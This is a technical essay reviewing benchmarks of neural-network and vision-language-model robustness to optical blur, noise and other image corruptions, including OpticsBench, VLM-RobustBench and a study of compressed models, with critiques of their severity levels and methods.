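They built $W$ from Zernike polynomials, a standard set of patterns on a disk that each correspond to a type of aberration. Astigmatism blurs lines differently depending on their orientation. Coma gives each point a comet-like tail, and trefoil gives it three arms. Spherical aberration arises when the edge of the lens focuses light at a different distance than the centre does. The kernels also differ between red, green and blue, which leaves coloured fringes around edges.

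Coma and trefoil differ most from the idealised test. Their kernels are lopsided, so they shift waves of different frequencies by different amounts as well as weakening them. A plot of how much amplitude survives at each frequency doesn't show these shifts.

### OpticsBench

Müller and colleagues turned these kernels into a benchmark called OpticsBench, with four corruptions at five levels. They matched each kernel to the disk blur of the same level in ImageNet-C, using the frequency at which half the amplitude survives, the area under the transfer curve, and the kernels' effects on standard camera test charts. They tested 70 networks on the ImageNet validation images.

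Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 when two tests rank the networks identically and averages 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The mean tau between disk blur and the aberrations was 0.276, so a network that beats another under disk blur also beats it under an aberration only about 64% of the time.

That is surprisingly low, because better networks tend to do better under any kind of blur. In the same paper's results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, the rankings agree much more closely. At level 3, the five ordinarily trained networks ranked in the same order under each of the four aberrations as under disk blur, except for one swapped pair of neighbours, which gives a tau of 0.8. The swapped networks were within about one percentage point of each other under disk blur. Five networks are too few to overturn a result from 70, but it would be worth recalculating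 tau from the 70 networks' accuracies before concluding that disk blur is a poor guide to real lenses.

Accuracy differed more clearly. The table shows results for DenseNet161, a convolutional network that scored 79% on the clean ImageNet-100 pictures. The last column shows results for the same architecture trained on pictures blurred with the optical kernels.

| Blur | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 3, after optical training |
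|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 55% | 32% | 14% | 50% |
| Astigmatism | 50% | 27% | 12% | 57% |
| Coma | 54% | 29% | 21% | 58% |
| Defocus with spherical aberration | 50% | 27% | 13% | 57% |
| Trefoil | 57% | 30% | 21% | 60% |

At level 5, coma and trefoil were about 6 points easier than disk blur. Their shapes may not be easier for networks, because the matching was approximate and these kernels may have been weaker. The last column is better evidence that shape matters. At level 3, disk blur was the easiest of the five before optical training and the hardest afterwards, and it was the only one missing from the training.

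Optical training also raised DenseNet161's accuracy from 10% to 25% in level-3 Gaussian noise and from 37% to 50% in fog. Jang and Tong's blur training had not helped in fog. One possible reason for the difference is that the ImageNet-100 networks had no other augmentation, so almost any variety in the training images might have helped.

It brought no benefit under AutoAttack. However, the reported attack had an L2 limit of only 4/255, which is a typical change of about 0.01 grey levels when spread over a 224×224 colour image. The result is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against attacks of ordinary strength.

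### What happens between the lens and the file

OpticsBench applies one kernel to the whole picture. In a real photograph, blur varies with distance and position in the frame. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, used 700 published lens designs to simulate more of how blur forms. They estimated distances throughout a sharp photograph, split the scene into layers, blurred each layer by the right amount and accounted for near objects hiding far ones.

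They also applied the blur before converting light into stored pixel values, which is the order in a real camera. That conversion is not linear. Where a blur mixes white and black equally, the camera stores a value of about 188 on the scale from 0 to 255, while a program that averages the stored values gives 128. Bright lights therefore spread much further in real defocus than in the usual simulation. Because the conversion follows the blur, it can also put back some of the high frequencies that the lens removed.

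Simulated blur and real defocus also differ in their noise. Gaussian blur applied to a finished photograph smooths away the sensor noise along with the detail. In a photograph taken out of focus, the detail is soft but the noise stays sharp, since the sensor adds it after the lens. A network that is fragile in high-frequency noise might handle simulated blur but fail on real defocus. Lee and colleagues made their pairs of sharp and blurred pictures to train networks that remove blur, but the pairs could also test this in classifiers.

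### Why severity levels are not comparable

The numbered levels of corruption benchmarks make it tempting to compare level 3 of blur with level 3 of noise. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much the levels actually change a picture. They used photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detectors. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

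$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared pixel change}),$$

for pixel values between 0 and 1, so a lower PSNR means a larger change. Another, LPIPS, compares the two pictures' representations inside a trained network, and a higher value means a larger change.

| Level 3 in the style of ImageNet-C | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.40 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.43 |
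| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.31 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.29 |

Level-3 fog is about 11 times as strong as level-3 Gaussian blur when measured by squared pixel change, but weaker when measured by LPIPS. A network that loses more accuracy to blur than to fog at the same severity level might therefore be more sensitive to blur, or the blur might have been the stronger distortion, depending on the measure.

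Severity levels can be inconsistent even for distortions with the same name. Becker and colleagues compared a version of "Gaussian blur" from ImageNet-C with one from research on image quality. Level 3 of the image-quality version (PSNR 27.4) is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C version (27.5), and level 1 of the image-quality version has no measurable effect. In the ImageNet-C style, level 3 of elastic distortion is milder than level 1.

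They propose labelling each degradation by its cause (the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing or the transfer of data) and its visible effect, and reporting its measured strength. This would prevent many bad comparisons. The scheme is less useful for questions about frequency, because Gaussian, defocus and glass blur all receive the same label although they treat fine detail differently. PSNR also combines changes at all frequencies into one number, so a tester interested in frequency would also need to report the spectrum of the change.

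File formats can also alter a corruption. The released ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, saved after the corruption was applied. JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of cosine waves and rounds the strengths of the finest waves most coarsely. At a quality setting of 85, for example, the standard table rounds the strength of the finest brightness wave to multiples of 30 grey levels. Mild Gaussian noise at level 1 changes that strength by about 13 levels, so where the picture has little fine detail of its own, rounding removes the change in roughly three quarters of blocks. The saved file therefore contains less high-frequency noise than the tester added, and generating the same corruption in memory and passing it straight to a network is a slightly different test.

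### Rankings that depend on strength

Testing at a single blur strength can also determine which network scores higher. In OpticsBench, a DenseNet161 with optical training scored 11 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-101 under level-3 disk blur, but both scored 22% under level 5.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with more natural changes. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually added one of 14 shifts, such as snow, fog, cartoon style or painting style. They tested over 40 classifiers at five shift strengths. A standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures in the comparison when the painting style was weak, but worse when it was strong. With the cartoon style, the architectures ranked in the same order at every strength.

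They also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength of the effect at which a classifier got it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many occurred at about the same strength of cartoon style, perhaps because the networks switched to the ImageNet label "comic book". If so, the test counted correct recognition of the style as a failure.

An image generator may change more than the intended feature or stop drawing the object. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out pictures that no longer showed the right class, and human checkers found about 1% of the remaining pictures still wrong. None of the 14 shifts is a blur, so the study does not show how often rankings change with $\sigma$. The study is still a good reason to report accuracy over a range of blur strengths.

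### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. All are open-weight and have 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

The benchmark has 49 ways of altering a picture. It applies 42 of them at three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, only once, which makes 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more reasoning and specialist knowledge. They also answered every question without the picture. The main results cover nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first.

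On MMBench, mild glass blur, which looks like slightly frosted glass, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points. Strong darkening made the picture far harder for a person to see but lowered scores by only 1.6 points. (A separate table lists a 4.0-point loss for the Qwen models under strong darkening. That can't be right, because the models switched from a right to a wrong answer on only about 3% of questions.) Strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 and 29 points respectively.

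Upsampling enlarges the picture, here by a factor of up to six. Saxena and colleagues attribute the damage to artefacts from interpolating the new pixels, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because enlarging a picture does not remove detail. Shrinking it to 15% of its size does remove detail, yet lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points. If the program cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, most of the scene would be missing, which would explain the losses much better. Enlarging a picture and then shrinking it back, without cropping, would show whether cropping was responsible.

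### Gaussian and defocus blur by model

Saxena and colleagues list the five most harmful alterations for each model at each strength, but they do not report every model's loss under Gaussian and defocus blur. Neither blur appears in any of the MMBench lists, so a model's loss from either one can be no larger than its fifth-largest loss. The table gives this upper limit at the highest strength, along with a corruption error averaged over all five kinds of blur in the benchmark.

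| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost, mild glass blur | Upper limit, strong Gaussian or defocus blur | Blur mCE (Gemma = 100) | Clean error (Gemma = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 7.0 | under 7 | 76 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 8.2 | 7.8 | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 5.6 | 5.7 | 59 | 63 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 10.7 | 12.7 | 101 | 93 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 9.3 | 12.7 | 81 | 74 |
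| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 9.5 | 11.4 | 93 | 91 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 7.4 | 7.8 | 80 | 78 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 6.3 | 8.7 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 10.7 | 11.4 | 100 | 100 |

The last two columns are close, so a model's blur score mostly reflects its accuracy on clean pictures. The InternVL models do slightly worse under blur than expected from their clean accuracy, but the blur score also includes glass and zoom blur.

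On MMMU-Pro, the mildest Gaussian blur raised average accuracy by less than half a point, probably by chance. Mild defocus blur lowered Gemma's accuracy on the same benchmark by 3.4 points, or about 18 questions.

The strongest Gaussian blur had a radius of 2.5 pixels. If this radius is the blur's $\sigma$, larger images were affected less. The blur would halve the amplitude at 75 cycles per image in a picture 1,000 pixels wide, but at 17 cycles per image in one 224 pixels wide.

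### Glass blur and other changes that move pixels

Glass blur is a poor test of which frequencies a model uses because it randomly swaps neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing the image with a Gaussian. The swapping breaks up outlines and creates new fine structure, so no transfer function can describe glass blur.

Comparing the mildest settings roughly separates the effect of blurring from that of moving pixels. Mild glass blur and mild Gaussian blur both had a width of 0.5 pixels. Gaussian blur could have lowered any model's MMBench score by at most 2.8 points, while glass blur lowered scores by 5.6 to 10.7 points. Most of the damage from glass blur must therefore have come from moving the pixels.

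This may also explain why glass blur became less harmful at higher strengths. The average loss for the Qwen models fell from 7.0 points at the mildest setting to 4.1 at the strongest. Saxena and colleagues list only the smoothing width for each strength. If the amount of swapping stayed the same, the stronger settings would have smoothed over more of the jagged edges that swapping created.

Some harmful changes don't alter the amount of energy at each frequency. Turning a picture upside down only changes the orientation and position of its waves, and inverting its colours only reverses the waves and changes the average brightness. Yet these changes lower MMBench scores by 10.3 and 10.1 points respectively. The scoring probably explains part of the drop, since the right answer to "What colour is the car?" or "What is above the table?" may change with the picture while the answer key stays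 the same.

### Guessing without the picture

Without any picture, the nine models still got 38% to 45% of the MMBench questions right. A model that sees nothing useful can fall back on such guesses, which hides some of the damage from blur. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the benefit of having the picture:

$$\text{share of visual benefit lost} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no picture}}}.$$

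Including the image raised scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur lowered scores less on MMMU-Pro (5.5 points, against 8.1 on MMBench), but it removed 45% of the gain from the image there, compared with about 17% on MMBench.

The correction becomes unreliable when the visual benefit is small. For Qwen3-VL-4B, having the picture added only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro. The average share of that benefit lost was −7%, which would mean that the alterations helped. Strong elastic distortion removed 104% of the benefit, which would mean that the distorted picture was worse than none. On 532 questions, these differences amount to two or three answers.

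Reasoning at length did not protect models from damaged pictures. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 50% on the clean MMMU-Pro questions, against 35% for the direct version. Under strong upsampling, its score fell by 23 points, compared with 9 for the direct version, probably because it had made better use of the clean pictures. A model can therefore seem robust to blur because it makes little use of the picture even when it is clean.

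### Compressed models under blur

Developers often shrink vision-language models to run on phones or robots, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested whether such models are more fragile under Gaussian blur. Erol compared the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2 with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4 bits per weight, using 100 pictures on which both models had been right. Two uncompressed Qwen models served as controls.

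| Model | Original pictures | Blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16-bit | 81% | 77% |

The evidence that compression to 4 bits makes a model more sensitive to blur is weaker than Erol acknowledges. Erol concludes that compression adds 3 points of sensitivity, while noting that the results only suggest a direction. But the two 7B models had the same accuracy on blurred pictures. They differed only on the original pictures, where the 4-bit model scored 100% because the study had selected pictures that this model got right. Selecting the pictures with a different model would remove this advantage.

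The blur was also weaker than its stated $\sigma$ of 2 pixels suggests. The kernel was 5 pixels wide, which cuts off most of the bell curve's tails and leaves an effective $\sigma$ of about 1.3 pixels. In an image 640 pixels wide, this blur leaves 88% of the amplitude at 40 cycles per image, the higher of the two estimates for the human channel. Captions also counted as correct if they shared at least one content word with the reference caption. A loss of 3 points under these conditions does not show that the models can do without fine detail.

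### Resizing and tiling

A vision-language model's software usually resizes a picture before the network receives it, so the network's input may differ from the picture the tester blurred. Suppose a tester applies a blur of $\sigma = 2$ pixels to a picture 896 pixels wide, which halves the amplitude at 84 cycles per image. One model shrinks the picture to 224 pixels, so it can't receive anything above 112 cycles horizontally or vertically, even without the blur. Another model cuts the full-size picture into tiles and would normally receive up to 448 cycles. The blur removes a small part of the first model's usual input and most of the second's. If the second model loses more accuracy, this difference may be the reason.

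Tiling also makes the units ambiguous. If the tiles are 224 pixels wide, 84 cycles per image is 21 cycles per tile, and it is unclear which measure matters to the network. Resizing can also move noise into a different frequency band. If the software shrinks the picture to 224 pixels without smoothing it first, noise at 150 cycles per image becomes noise at 74.

Under blur, SmolVLM2 lost 3 points and the smaller Qwen model lost 4, a difference of one answer. Erol had expected models with a fixed input size, such as SmolVLM2, to lose more than the Qwen models, which process images at varying resolutions.

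A tester can avoid most of these problems by adding the blur or noise after the resizing, directly to the network's input. To separate vision from guessing, the tester can train a simple classifier on the output of the model's vision encoder, using both sharp and blurred pictures. If this classifier recognises the objects in new blurred pictures but the full model answers wrongly, the encoder's output contained the necessary information and the rest of the model did not use it correctly.
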